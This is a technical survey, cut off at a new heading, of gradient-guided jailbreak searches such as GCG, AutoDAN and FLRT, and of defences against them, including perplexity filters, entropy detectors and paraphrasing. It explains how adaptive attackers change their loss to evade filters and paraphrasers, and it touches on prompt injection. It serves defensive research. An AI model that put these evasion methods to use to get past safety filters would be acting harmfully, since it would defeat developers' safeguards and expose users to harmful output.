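# Defences against gradient-based prompt attacks on language models, and how they hold up against adaptive attackers

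## How gradient-guided prompt attacks work, and what it means to test a defence

A gradient-based prompt attack is an automated search for text that makes a language model answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. The search uses the model's gradients, the same derivatives that guide training, to decide which changes to the text are worth trying. Such searches were unreliable against chat models until *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) algorithm. Defenders have since tried filters that reject odd-looking text, software that rewrites a prompt before the model processes it, further training, detectors that monitor the model's internal signals, and keeping the model's weights secret. It is hard to judge whether any of these defences works without knowing how the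 search runs and what a fair test involves.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the sequence and repeating the process. To compute the probabilities, the model first turns each token into an embedding, a long vector of numbers, and its output varies continuously with those numbers. Tokens are discrete, so there is no token halfway between "river" and "lamp". Much of the difficulty of attacking language models comes from this mismatch between continuous embeddings and discrete tokens.

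A model trained only on web text will continue harmful text much as it continues any other, so developers fine-tune it on example conversations and human ratings of its answers until it declines certain requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. Early jailbreaks were scenarios written by hand, and a good one took ingenuity and patience. GCG instead searches for an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens added to the end of the unchanged request. The suffix usually looks like gibberish. It has to work from inside the user's message, because the chat software wraps that message in a system prompt and role markers that the user cannot edit.

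### The objective: a compliant opening

A search needs a score to improve. One could score a suffix by the probability of a complete harmful answer, but Zou and colleagues saw two problems with that. A request has many acceptable answers, so fixing one is arbitrary, and an answer to one request is no use for the next. They score only the opening. The attacker picks a target *y* that affirms the request, of the form "Sure, here is" followed by the request's own words, and minimises the target-forcing loss:

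$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y_1,\dots,y_H \mid x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{H} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

Here *x* is the whole input, including the suffix, and *H* is the number of tokens in the target. A loss of 2.3 means the model gives the target opening a probability of about 10%, and a loss of 0.1 means about 90%. The objective does not specify the rest of the answer. It relies on the fact that after a model agrees to a request, the most likely continuation is usually to carry it out.

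The target repeats the request because a target of "Sure" alone could lead the search to a suffix that cancels the request and asks for a joke instead. The model would then say "Sure" but produce nothing harmful.

A low loss does not guarantee that an attack will succeed. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) reports that, among the candidates GCG visited on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, some low-loss suffixes failed while some higher-loss suffixes worked. In the failures, the first target token had a much higher loss than the tokens after it. The model opened with a word such as "Sorry", and the rest of the reply followed from that opening. *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) also found that the first token's loss stayed high, and introduced a search that targets that token first.

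On 30 requests, Liao and Sun raised GCG's success on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 20% to 77% just by trying every candidate suffix from the search, instead of only the one with the lowest loss, as is standard. A failed run may have produced thousands of working suffixes that were never tried, so the standard procedure can make a defence look much stronger than it is.

### One step of the search

The suffix has a fixed number of token slots, 20 in the standard set-up, and starts as filler. Each step of GCG changes the token in one slot. With a vocabulary of, say, 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 possible changes. Running the model on all of them to find the best would be impractical, so GCG uses the gradient to narrow the list.

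To get a gradient for something as discrete as a token, GCG writes each token as a one-hot vector: a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's own position and 0 everywhere else. The model multiplies this vector by its table of embeddings, so the loss is a differentiable function of all the entries, even though only vectors with a single 1 correspond to text. One backward pass through the model (the computation that produces gradients) therefore yields, for each slot *i*, a vector $g_i$ with one entry per token in the vocabulary. Swapping token *a* for token *b* takes the entry for *a* from 1 to 0 and the entry for *b* from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in loss is

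$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx g_i[b] - g_i[a]$$

A single backward pass prices every possible swap in every slot. A step then runs as follows.

1. For each slot, keep the *k* tokens with the most negative gradient entries. The standard value of *k* is 256.
2. Draw a batch of 512 candidates. Each is the current suffix with one swap, in a random slot, to a random token from that slot's shortlist.
3. Run the model on every candidate and compute its true loss.
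4. Adopt the candidate with the lowest true loss and begin again.

With 20 slots the shortlists hold 5,120 swaps between them, so a step tests a tenth of them at most.

Step 3 is where the compute goes, and a small example shows why the search cannot do without it. Take an invented vocabulary of five tokens and a suffix of two slots that currently reads "river of". Suppose the loss is 2.30, and the backward pass returns these entries:

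| Token | Gradient entry, slot 1 | Gradient entry, slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| lamp | −0.9 | +0.4 |
| river | +0.3 (current) | −0.2 |
| seven | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| blue | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| of | +0.1 | +0.2 (current) |

Putting "lamp" in slot 1 should change the loss by −0.9 − 0.3 = −1.2, the largest drop on offer. With *k* = 2 the shortlist for slot 1 is "lamp" and "seven", and for slot 2 it is "blue" and "river". Say the random draw picks three of these four swaps. The model now runs on each of the three:

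| Candidate | Estimated loss | True loss | Probability of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lamp of" | 1.10 | 2.60 | 7% |
| "seven of" | 1.60 | 1.75 | 17% |
| "river blue" | 1.70 | 1.20 | 30% |

The swap that the gradient ranked first makes the target less likely than before. The one it ranked last of the three triples the target's probability, and GCG adopts it. The gradient misranked them because it gives a linear approximation, which is accurate only for tiny movements, and exchanging one token for another is a large jump across a strongly curved function. The draw also missed "of" → "river", so GCG doesn't test that swap, which might have been better still. In the algorithm as Zou and colleagues published it, the best candidate in the batch replaces the current suffix even when its loss is higher, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

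Recent evidence suggests that the gradient contributes less to gradient-guided attacks than their name implies. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) compared 14 search algorithms on four open models with equal computing budgets. A variant of GCG that replaces the gradient with random numbers ranked about level with GCG. A defence that only disrupts the gradient therefore does not hinder such a search.

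A variant of the algorithm searches for a universal suffix, one string that works on many requests. It sums the losses and gradients over a set of training requests, adding each new request only after the current suffix works on the earlier ones. It can also sum over several models, and some suffixes found this way worked on commercial systems whose weights the attackers had never seen.

### What it costs, and where it came from

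A GCG search that runs for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step evaluates the model 256,000 times to produce one 20-token suffix. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) puts a search over two models at 513,000 evaluations, which fits 512 candidates plus one gradient computation per step and per model. It estimates that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers, where a handful of gradient computations can be enough. Liao and Sun logged 122 hours for separate searches on 100 requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat, a little over an hour each. That is manageable for an individual, but a researcher testing ten defences on several models with hundreds of requests each has an obvious incentive to run a smaller search.

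Most of GCG came from earlier work. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the one-hot gradient to fool a classifier that read news stories character by character and sorted them by topic. One backward pass estimated the best character to flip, and a beam search, which carries several partial solutions forward, combined the flips. Changing about 4% of the characters was enough on average. Retraining the classifier on such attacks cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 69%. The paper attributes the remaining success to training on a quick attack but testing with the stronger beam search.

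Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, then searched for short sequences that push a model to a chosen output when added to any input. On a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, a trigger cut accuracy from about 90% to below 1% on the cases where it does follow.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) developed *AutoPrompt* to find prompts that bring out what a model has learned, such as facts or the tone of a film review, not to attack models. Its search uses gradients to shortlist tokens, then runs the model once to test each one. Almost the only difference between AutoPrompt and GCG is that AutoPrompt fixes one slot in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG draws its candidates from all the slots at once.

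Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, using the same batch size and number of steps for both. In the first test, each method had to make a model output an exact harmful string. On Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, AutoPrompt produced 25% of the strings and GCG 88%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt produced 3% and GCG 57%. In the second test, each method used a single universal suffix on 100 requests not used in the search. Both succeeded on 98% of requests on Vicuna, but on Llama-2 AutoPrompt reached 35% and GCG 84%.

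A tester using only AutoPrompt would have concluded that Llama-2's training had more or less solved the problem of forced strings. But both rows of the table use the same weights, and the results differ because the search improved.

### Who the attacker is, and how to count success

GCG needs white-box access, which means the attacker has all the model's weights and can therefore compute its gradients and read its internal states. With black-box access, the attacker can only send queries. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes black-box attackers who see the model's probabilities from those who see only text, because the probabilities let an attacker compute a loss without gradients. Grey-box access lies in between. For example, the attacker might have the language model's weights but not those of a detector that screens its inputs.

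Researchers disagree about which attackers a defence should be tested against. Jain and colleagues treat white-box robustness as an aspiration and grey-box robustness as the practical goal, because an attacker who has the weights can fine-tune away the model's refusals and doesn't need an adversarial suffix. They also propose limiting the attacker's compute, because real attackers have limited resources and a defence is useful if it multiplies the compute an attack needs. Nasr and colleagues start from the cryptographic principle that the enemy knows the system, and they give the attacker ample compute. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day is not secure by cryptographic standards.

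Both positions are reasonable, and the two kinds of test serve different purposes. A company that serves a model through an interface wants to know what outsiders could do to it in the near term, and a grey-box test comes closer to measuring that. But if a grey-box attack fails, the weakness may be gone or the attacker may have been unable to see it, and only a white-box test, which gives the attacker full access to the system, can distinguish the two.

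White-box access also permits an embedding-space attack, in which the attacker adjusts the embedding vectors directly instead of searching for text. Ordinary gradient descent works there, with no shortlist or swaps. Nobody can type such vectors into a chat window, so the attack threatens only models that attackers run on their own machines. It is still a useful test, because every real prompt is also a sequence of embedding vectors, so if no vectors could break a model, no text could either. But a successful embedding attack does not prove that a text prompt could also break the model.

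Prompt injection is a related threat in which a third party works against the user, whereas in a jailbreak the user works against the developer's rules. The third party hides instructions in a web page, an e-mail or other data that the model processes for the user, perhaps to extract private files or send messages in the user's name. The attacker can use the same search method as in a jailbreak, but with a different target, and puts the optimised string in the data.

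The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted requests on which the attack obtains the forbidden behaviour. A simple way to judge success is to check the reply against a list of phrases. Jain and colleagues scored an attack as successful if the reply contained none of 29 strings, among them "I'm sorry", "As an AI", "illegal" and "Hello!". This method errs in both directions, because it counts fluent nonsense as a jailbreak and treats a fully compliant answer as a refusal if it mentions that the act is illegal. Other researchers use a trained classifier or read the replies themselves.

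Published attack success rates (ASRs) for the same algorithm on the same model vary widely. Using one GCG suffix for many requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zou and colleagues reported 84% on requests from their own benchmark, AdvBench, with human judgement where needed. Liao and Sun got 23% on 30 AdvBench requests, counting a reply only if a phrase list and a classifier both flagged it as harmful. Liu and colleagues reported 19.5% on the test set of HarmBench, a later benchmark with its own classifier. The requests and search settings differ as well as the judges, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to scoring. An ASR is hard to interpret without its judge, requests and search budget, and comparing a defence's figure from one paper with an attack's figure from another is even less informative. The ASR also depends on how repeated attempts are counted. For one closed model whose replies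 varied at random, Zou and colleagues sampled eight replies and counted a success if any of them complied.

The most visible drawback of a defence is false positives, the harmless requests it blocks. The attack success rate (ASR) does not count these, so a defence that refuses every request has an ASR of zero. One simple filter that Jain and colleagues tried stopped the attack strings but also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts, too many for any commercial service.

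### What image classifiers taught about testing

The simplest test of a defence is a static one, which feeds the defended model strings that have broken models before and counts how many succeed. A slightly better test runs a known search such as GCG afresh on the defended model, without adapting the search to the defence. A stronger test is an adaptive evaluation, in which the attacker knows the defence and redesigns the attack to defeat it. If a filter scores prompts for oddness, the attacker adds that score to the loss and searches for a suffix that keeps both the score and the original loss low. If the defence rewrites the prompt, the attacker searches for a suffix that still works after rewriting.

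Researchers learned from work on image classifiers to insist on testing defences against adaptive attackers. An adversarial example is a picture with small changes, often invisible to a person, that make the classifier give the wrong label. Pixel values vary continuously, so an attacker can follow the gradient directly, and attacks on undefended classifiers succeed almost immediately. When defences appeared, many of their inventors correctly reported that gradient attacks had stopped working.

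*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018) explained that some defences blocked gradient-based attacks only by making the gradients useless to the attacker, and left the classifier about as easy to fool as before. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways this happens. A defence can shatter the gradient by adding a step that has no derivative or is numerically unstable. It can randomise the network or its input, so that the gradient points in a different direction each time. Or it can repeatedly feed the output of one network evaluation into the next, until the gradient vanishes or explodes.

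None of this stops an attacker who knows about it. They can compute the gradient using a smooth approximation of any step that has no derivative, and average over many draws if the defence is random. Athalye and colleagues developed a technique for each type of obfuscation and circumvented seven of the nine defences accepted for 2018 by ICLR, a leading conference.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combinations of weak defences, including a set of detectors working together. The combinations were hardly more resilient than their component defences against attacks written for the combination.

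By 2020, researchers proposing defences were including adaptive attacks in their own papers, but these attacks were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen defences that had been tested this way, all from the main machine-learning conferences, and broke every one. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because someone has to study each defence and tune the attack to it. A paper that reports an adaptive attack therefore may not have tested its defence well, especially when the testing was done by the defence's inventors, who are best placed to break it but have the least reason to.

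In 2023 it was unclear how much of this carried over from images to text. Jain and colleagues pointed out that optimising over discrete tokens takes so much computation, and the available optimisers are so weak, that an attacker who also has to satisfy a filter may fail. They left open whether filtering and rewriting might therefore be stronger for language models than they had ever been for images, or whether better optimisers might come along. They also noted a 2022 image defence that cleans the picture before classification. Nobody had yet broken it, but two analyses hinted that it was insecure and that attacking it just took too much computation.

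Two years later, Nasr and colleagues treated the same difficulty as a reason to doubt defences that had survived gradient attacks. In image research, the standard gradient attack was strong and took little compute, so surviving it was good evidence that a defence worked. In text, gradient attacks are slow, need careful tuning, and often do worse than a skilled person writing prompts by hand, so surviving an unmodified run of GCG is weak evidence. They complain that most evaluations of language model defences still rely on such runs or on fixed lists of old attack strings, and they consider the testing worse than it was in image research a decade earlier.

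A low attack success rate can therefore mean either that the defence removed the weakness, so that few or no suffixes still work, or that it stopped only the search that was tried, and a better search could still find working suffixes. AutoPrompt's 3% success rate on Llama-2 was an example of the second case. For each defence since 2023, the evidence for telling the two apart comes from attackers who knew the defence, included it in their objective, searched more extensively than the defender had, and switched to a gradient-free search when the gradients became unreliable.

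## Perplexity filters and fluent attacks, from 2023

GCG suffixes usually look like gibberish, so an easy defence might be to measure how odd a prompt is and refuse it if the score is too high. A language model can measure this because it is trained to predict text. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) tried this defence in August, within weeks of GCG's publication. In September, Jain and colleagues tested two such filters and also attacked them. The filters stopped ordinary GCG almost completely, but did much worse once attackers had search methods that could produce readable text.

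### How the filters score a prompt

The log perplexity of a prompt is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that a language model gives its tokens:

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here *x* is a prompt of *n* tokens, and scores are in nats because the logarithms are natural. A token with a probability of 5% scores 3 nats, and one with a probability of about 1 in 8,000 scores 9. Perplexity is the exponential of the average score, so an average of 3 nats gives a perplexity of 20.

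Jain and colleagues used the defended model itself to compute perplexity. Their plain filter refuses a prompt if its log perplexity exceeds a threshold. Their windowed filter splits the prompt into consecutive ten-token chunks and refuses it if any chunk exceeds a threshold. They set each threshold to the highest score found in AdvBench's harmful requests with no suffix attached, scoring whole requests for the plain filter and ten-token windows for the windowed one. Neither filter therefore blocks a bare AdvBench request, so the filters only have to detect the suffix and the model's own training has to handle requests without one.

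Suppose a prompt has 40 ordinary tokens at 3 nats each, followed by a 20-token suffix at 9 nats each. The average over all 60 tokens is 5 nats, a perplexity of about 148. A ten-token window inside the suffix averages 9 nats, a perplexity of about 8,100. *ArtPrompt* (2024), which introduced a jailbreak that draws words in text characters, applied Jain and colleagues' rule using GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, and got a threshold of 175.57, or about 5.2 nats. The example prompt's average would fall just under that threshold. An attacker could also add 100 ordinary tokens, which would lower the prompt's average to 3.75 nats, but the window inside the suffix would still average 9.

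Alon and Kamfonas also measured prompt perplexity with GPT-2. They ran GCG against Vicuna-7B for 50 hours on one GPU and collected 1,407 prompts with suffixes. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. Excluding prompts whose suffix was still the search's initial filler, all were above 200.

Perplexity filters can block harmless prompts. Alon and Kamfonas scored about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven sources, and some had ten times the perplexity of the attacks. A single word in the middle of a conversation can have very high perplexity, as can code, mathematics, misspelt English and text in other languages. A threshold high enough to allow all of these would also allow the attacks.

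Many of the odd but harmless prompts were very short, though, while a prompt with a GCG suffix is always fairly long. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on only the prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. They measured performance with F2, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, giving more weight to the first. A threshold of 1,000 on perplexity alone, which was close to the best possible, scored 87.2% on the test set. The classifier scored 94.2% and caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts.

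The perplexity filter caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set. They had about the same perplexity as regular text, and perplexity does not measure what the user is requesting.

### Adding perplexity to the attacker's loss

Jain and colleagues began with a static test. They optimised suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, two open chat models, and tried them on five models in all. Without a filter, the attack success rate ranged from 4% to 96%. The plain filter let through at most 1% of the attack prompts on any model, and the windowed filter let through none.

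Jain and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack, which adds a perplexity term to the target-forcing loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

Setting α to 0 gives ordinary GCG, while setting it to 1 makes the search optimise only for fluency, without regard to the target. At α = 0.1, nearly all the attacks got past the plain filter, but only about 20% got past the windowed one. At higher values of α, the attack's success rate fell below that of requests with no suffix.

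The length of the suffix mattered too. These are the results at α = 0.1:

| Suffix length | Attack success rate | Share passing the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |

A short suffix is more likely to share its windows with ordinary text. If five suffix tokens at 9 nats each fall in the same window as five ordinary tokens at 3, the window averages only 6. But a five-token suffix gives the search fewer tokens to optimise, which may be why ten tokens did best. The two columns measure breaking the model and passing the filter separately. If the two were independent, a ten-token suffix would do both on about 17% of requests.

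Jain and colleagues concluded that the filter works even against a white-box attacker, at least with the optimisers available at the time. But they based this on one search algorithm, run with the same compute budget as the original GCG. The attack's loss also had a single perplexity term, with no extra penalty for the window with the highest perplexity, so the attack was not especially well suited to evading the stricter, windowed filter.

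The filters also wrongly flagged some everyday instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark, about 6% for the plain filter and 9% for the windowed filter, averaged over the five models. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2% on ChatGLM to 16% on Guanaco. Jain and colleagues suggested that a system could pass suspicious prompts to another defence, such as paraphrasing, instead of refusing them, or use the scores to help identify malicious users.

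Researchers still set the threshold in much the same way. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) attacks a perplexity filter, among other defences, and sets the filter's threshold at the highest GPT-2 perplexity of the unmodified harmful requests to keep false positives at zero. This guarantees zero false positives only on the requests used to set the threshold. Jain and colleagues' thresholds also flagged none of the requests used to set them, but they flagged 6% of everyday prompts.

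### Searches that write readable text

In October 2023, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues explained in *AutoDAN* why GCG struggles to produce readable text, and built a search that does better. GCG starts with a fixed number of token slots and changes them in any order. Changing an early token can make everything after it stop making sense, so a swap that helps the attack will often make the sentence incoherent. AutoDAN instead writes from left to right, as language models do, adding one token at a time to the end of the prompt and leaving earlier tokens unchanged.

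To choose the next token, AutoDAN first scores every token *v* in the vocabulary:

$$s(v) = w_1\, g[v] + \log p(v \mid \text{prompt so far})$$

The first term, weighted by $w_1$, estimates how much *v* would help the attack. It uses the gradient of the target's log probability, so positive entries favour the attacker. The second term is the log probability that the model gives *v* as the next token, which is high for tokens that read naturally. AutoDAN shortlists the tokens with the best scores, then runs the model on each to replace the gradient estimate with the target's true log probability. It then draws the new token at random, favouring those with better scores. GCG also shortlists tokens and then tests them, but a shortlist based only on the attack's gradient would contain almost nothing readable.

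Because the search adds the two terms, the attack term mainly affects the choice of token where several tokens are about equally likely. Zhu and colleagues give the example of the word "by", which many different words could follow. The model gives these words similar log probabilities, so a small difference in the attack term is enough to decide between them. After "by inject", nearly all the probability is on "ing", and the same difference doesn't change the choice.

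Zhu and colleagues ran AutoDAN many times and compared it with GCG using perplexity penalties of various weights. AutoDAN found suffixes with both high success rates and low perplexity, lower than that of typical harmless prompts. GCG could not achieve both at once. Jain and colleagues' claim therefore held for GCG, and they were right to limit it to existing optimisers, since AutoDAN, a better one, appeared about a month later.

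Zhu and colleagues point out that a perplexity filter checks whether a prompt is readable. AutoDAN's prompts are readable, so the filter can score them correctly and still let them through, and making it more accurate would not help. In image research, by contrast, attackers beat a detector by finding inputs that it misclassifies.

AutoDAN's readable prompts also transferred better than GCG's to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when Zhu and colleagues used only one surrogate model. An attacker who lacks the target's weights might therefore prefer readable text even if there were no filter.

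Other researchers soon found different ways to generate fluent text. BEAST (2024) also works from left to right, but uses a beam search and extends its partial suffixes with tokens to which the model assigns high probability. AdvPrompter (2024) trains a small language model to write the suffixes. A second method called AutoDAN (2023), unrelated to Zhu and colleagues' method, uses a genetic algorithm that recombines the best prompts found so far and needs only black-box access.

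### Fluent student-teacher red-teaming

Thompson and Sklar (July 2024) judged in *FLRT* that token-level searches were still either not fluent or too weak to reliably break the best-defended models, such as Llama-2 and Phi-3. The best fluent white-box attack they knew of succeeded on 67% of AdvBench requests on Llama-2. Their own method, fluent student-teacher red-teaming, changed both the attack's target and its measure of fluency.

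The target had to change because Llama-2 often produced the compliant opening and then refused in the next clause. Sometimes the search only found a prompt containing part of the target string, which the model then repeated. Thompson and Sklar fine-tuned a copy of the model on 2,500 harmful answers so that it no longer refused, then used it as a teacher. Their search optimises the prompt to force only the first few tokens of the reply and, for the rest, to bring the original model's predictions close to the teacher's. A variant matches the two models' internal activations instead.

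Penalising perplexity did not guarantee readable text. The search found strings that had low perplexity under the target model but that a person would call nonsense, including one with a perplexity of 17.6 under Llama-2-7B. It also produced strings that repeated the same token dozens of times, because a token that has just appeared several times in a row is likely to appear again. Thompson and Sklar addressed these problems by averaging the perplexity over several models and adding a penalty for repetition.

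A filter has the same weakness if it scores prompts with a model whose weights the attacker has, because the attacker can optimise against that model and may get nonsense through. The choice of scoring model matters even without such an attack. *LatentBreak* (2025), which tests several perplexity detectors, notes that some models are better than others at detecting a suffix from a local rise in perplexity.

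Thompson and Sklar also let the search insert and delete tokens, and used longer prompts. On Llama-2-7B the method succeeded on 96% of 520 AdvBench requests at a perplexity of 33, as judged by GPT-4o. It succeeded on more than 93% of requests on Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, also at a perplexity below about 33, and on 95% on Phi-3 at a higher perplexity. They then searched for a single fluent prompt to use on many requests. It worked on 88% to 90% of requests it had not been optimised for, across Llama-2-7B, Phi-3-mini and Vicuna-7B, at an average perplexity of 118.

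Both perplexities are far below 1,000, which most of Alon and Kamfonas's GCG prompts exceeded. The comparison is rough because the scores came from different models.

### One fluency limit for every attack

Boreiko and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, aim to make such comparisons fair. A threat model specifies what an attacker may do. They argue that perplexity filters had become so common that every attack effectively needed low perplexity, yet each paper measured it with a different language model. Scores from different models are not comparable, and it is hard to explain why a neural network gives a particular string its score.

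They replaced the neural network with an N-gram model, which estimates probabilities by counting short runs of tokens in a large collection of text. With runs of two, for example, the probability of "lamp" after "river" is the number of times "river lamp" occurs in the collection, divided by the number of times "river" occurs. The score doesn't depend on which model is under attack. If a prompt scores badly, anyone can look up which pair of tokens was responsible.

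The threat model limits N-gram perplexity and counts the total computation an attack uses. Boreiko and colleagues adapted five attacks to it: GCG, a random search, the genetic AutoDAN, BEAST, and PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to break another. Under these conditions, the attacks succeeded less often against recent safety-trained models than earlier papers had reported. Attacks that search over tokens did better than those that use a language model to write the prompt.

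The fluency limit therefore hinders attackers, but it does not keep determined ones out. Boreiko and colleagues also got past a filter that uses the target model's own perplexity, the kind Jain and colleagues had tested, by adapting attacks to it. This is direct evidence against the early hope that discrete optimisation would be too hard for attackers who also had to satisfy a filter.

### Looking at single tokens

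If a window is too long, it averages the suffix together with ordinary text, and if it is too short, one rare word can set it off. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu et al., 2025) labels each token separately. It compares each token's probability under the language model with its probability if characters were picked at random. Because a search usually leaves its tokens in one block, the method also favours labels that form unbroken stretches. The labels show where the suffix is, so a defender could in principle remove it. The method still depends on the tokens being surprising, which fluent attacks try to avoid.

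Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for a weaker signal that lasts longer. They measure entropy, which is how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. Their reasoning, which fits how AutoDAN works, is that an attacker who wants to stay fluent needs positions where many tokens would read naturally, and entropy is high at those positions.

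The detector takes the typical entropy and its usual spread from the system prompt, which stays the same for every user. It then expresses each entropy in the user's message as a standardised difference $Z_t$ from that baseline and keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t)$$

The detector raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. Suppose the baseline is 2 nats with a spread of 1. A suffix that holds the entropy at 2.5 nats for thirty tokens adds 15 to the total, although no single token looks strange. A single position at 6 nats adds only 4.

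Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this on 1,012 attack prompts made with GCG, both AutoDANs, BEAST and AdvPrompter. They matched these with 1,012 harmless prompts, chosen so that their perplexities had the same distribution as those of the fluent attacks. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Llama-2-7B, this chance was 0.46 for whole-prompt perplexity, 0.77 for the best windowed filter and 0.88 for the new detector. The matching makes whole-prompt perplexity useless by design, so the 0.46 does not show how it would do on real traffic. The windowed result shows that many fluent attacks still contain short stretches that stand out.

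They also tried the running total on the negative log probability of each token, the quantity behind ordinary perplexity, and it did better still, at 0.92. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding up small deviations, and entropy was not essential. But the evaluation was static with respect to the new detector. Some of the GCG suffixes in the benchmark were also optimised to evade a guard model, but none of the attacks tried to keep the entropy steady, which Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge an adaptive attacker might do.

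### Where a filter is still useful

A perplexity filter still stops unmodified GCG. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that the filter need not add any computation, because the model already computes the probabilities as it processes a prompt. This report on Google's Gemini models deals with prompt injection, where the filter can score just the untrusted text, such as an e-mail that the model has retrieved. The filter did well on unreadable attacks and poorly on readable ones. It can also raise false alarms when an e-mail contains code, web addresses or mathematics.

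The filter also means that an attack takes more resources. Thompson and Sklar needed a fine-tuned copy of the target, several models to score fluency, and longer prompts than GCG uses. These requirements would deter someone who has only downloaded the GCG code, but not a capable attacker with a few GPUs. Once such an attacker has found a universal prompt, anyone can copy it.

A defender can also use the score to choose which prompts to send to a separate guard model. Alshaalan and Rodrigues simulated this on a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks. Windowed perplexity saved 18% of the calls to the guard model, the first version of Llama Guard, and their entropy detector saved 42%. Both setups detected attacks about as well as running the guard model on every prompt. The researchers picked the thresholds on the same stream, so the savings may be smaller in practice. The risk is that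 an attack fluent enough to score below the threshold never reaches the guard model.

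## Paraphrasing, retokenising and voting over altered prompts, from 2023

A perplexity filter tries to recognise an attack. A defender can skip that step and alter every prompt a little, whether or not it looks odd. This relies on optimised suffixes being brittle and ordinary requests being sturdy. GCG picks each token of a suffix for its exact effect alongside the others, so replacing a few of them may spoil the attack, while a person's question usually keeps its meaning after a typo or a rewording. From 2023, researchers tried rewording prompts, splitting their tokens, scrambling some of their characters, deleting their endings and adding noise to their embeddings. (A related approach leaves the user's text alone and appends defensive text found by optimisation.)

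### Rewording the prompt

For *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt in at most 100 tokens, then ran the chat model on the paraphrase instead of the original. They used the same suffixes as in their test of perplexity filters. These were the attack success rates:

| Model | Attack, no defence | Attack, paraphrased | Request with no suffix |
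|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, usually ignored the suffix and reworded only the request. On Vicuna and Guanaco, the attack then did hardly better than a request with no suffix. Paraphrasing can't be expected to do much more, because the model still has to refuse the plain request. Alpaca complied with 95% of plain requests, so removing the suffix made little difference. The attack's success rate on Alpaca fell slightly, to 88%, because ChatGPT sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request and returned an apology. An attacker therefore has to get past the paraphraser's refusals as well as the chat model's.

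Paraphrasing requires an extra model call for each prompt and makes the answers worse. On AlpacaEval's everyday instructions, performance fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues suspect the loss would be larger for prompts with worked examples. Because paraphrasing lowers performance, they would use it only on prompts that a filter has flagged.

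Jain and colleagues also devised an attack on the paraphraser. The attacker first finds a string that breaks the chat model, then searches for a prompt that makes the paraphraser output that string. The second search can use the same target-forcing loss as before, with the adversarial string as the target in place of "Sure, here is". They tried this with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the paraphraser, and it returned all ten tokens of the target string correctly.

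This was a single demonstration, so it does not give a success rate over many requests. The threat is still plausibly general, because Zou and colleagues had already used GCG to make the same model output exact strings 57% of the time. Jain and colleagues thought existing optimisers could defeat a paraphraser if the attacker has its weights, whereas they had found the perplexity filter hard to beat. They expected the attack to be much harder when the paraphraser and its instructions are secret, but did not test this.

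### Splitting the tokens

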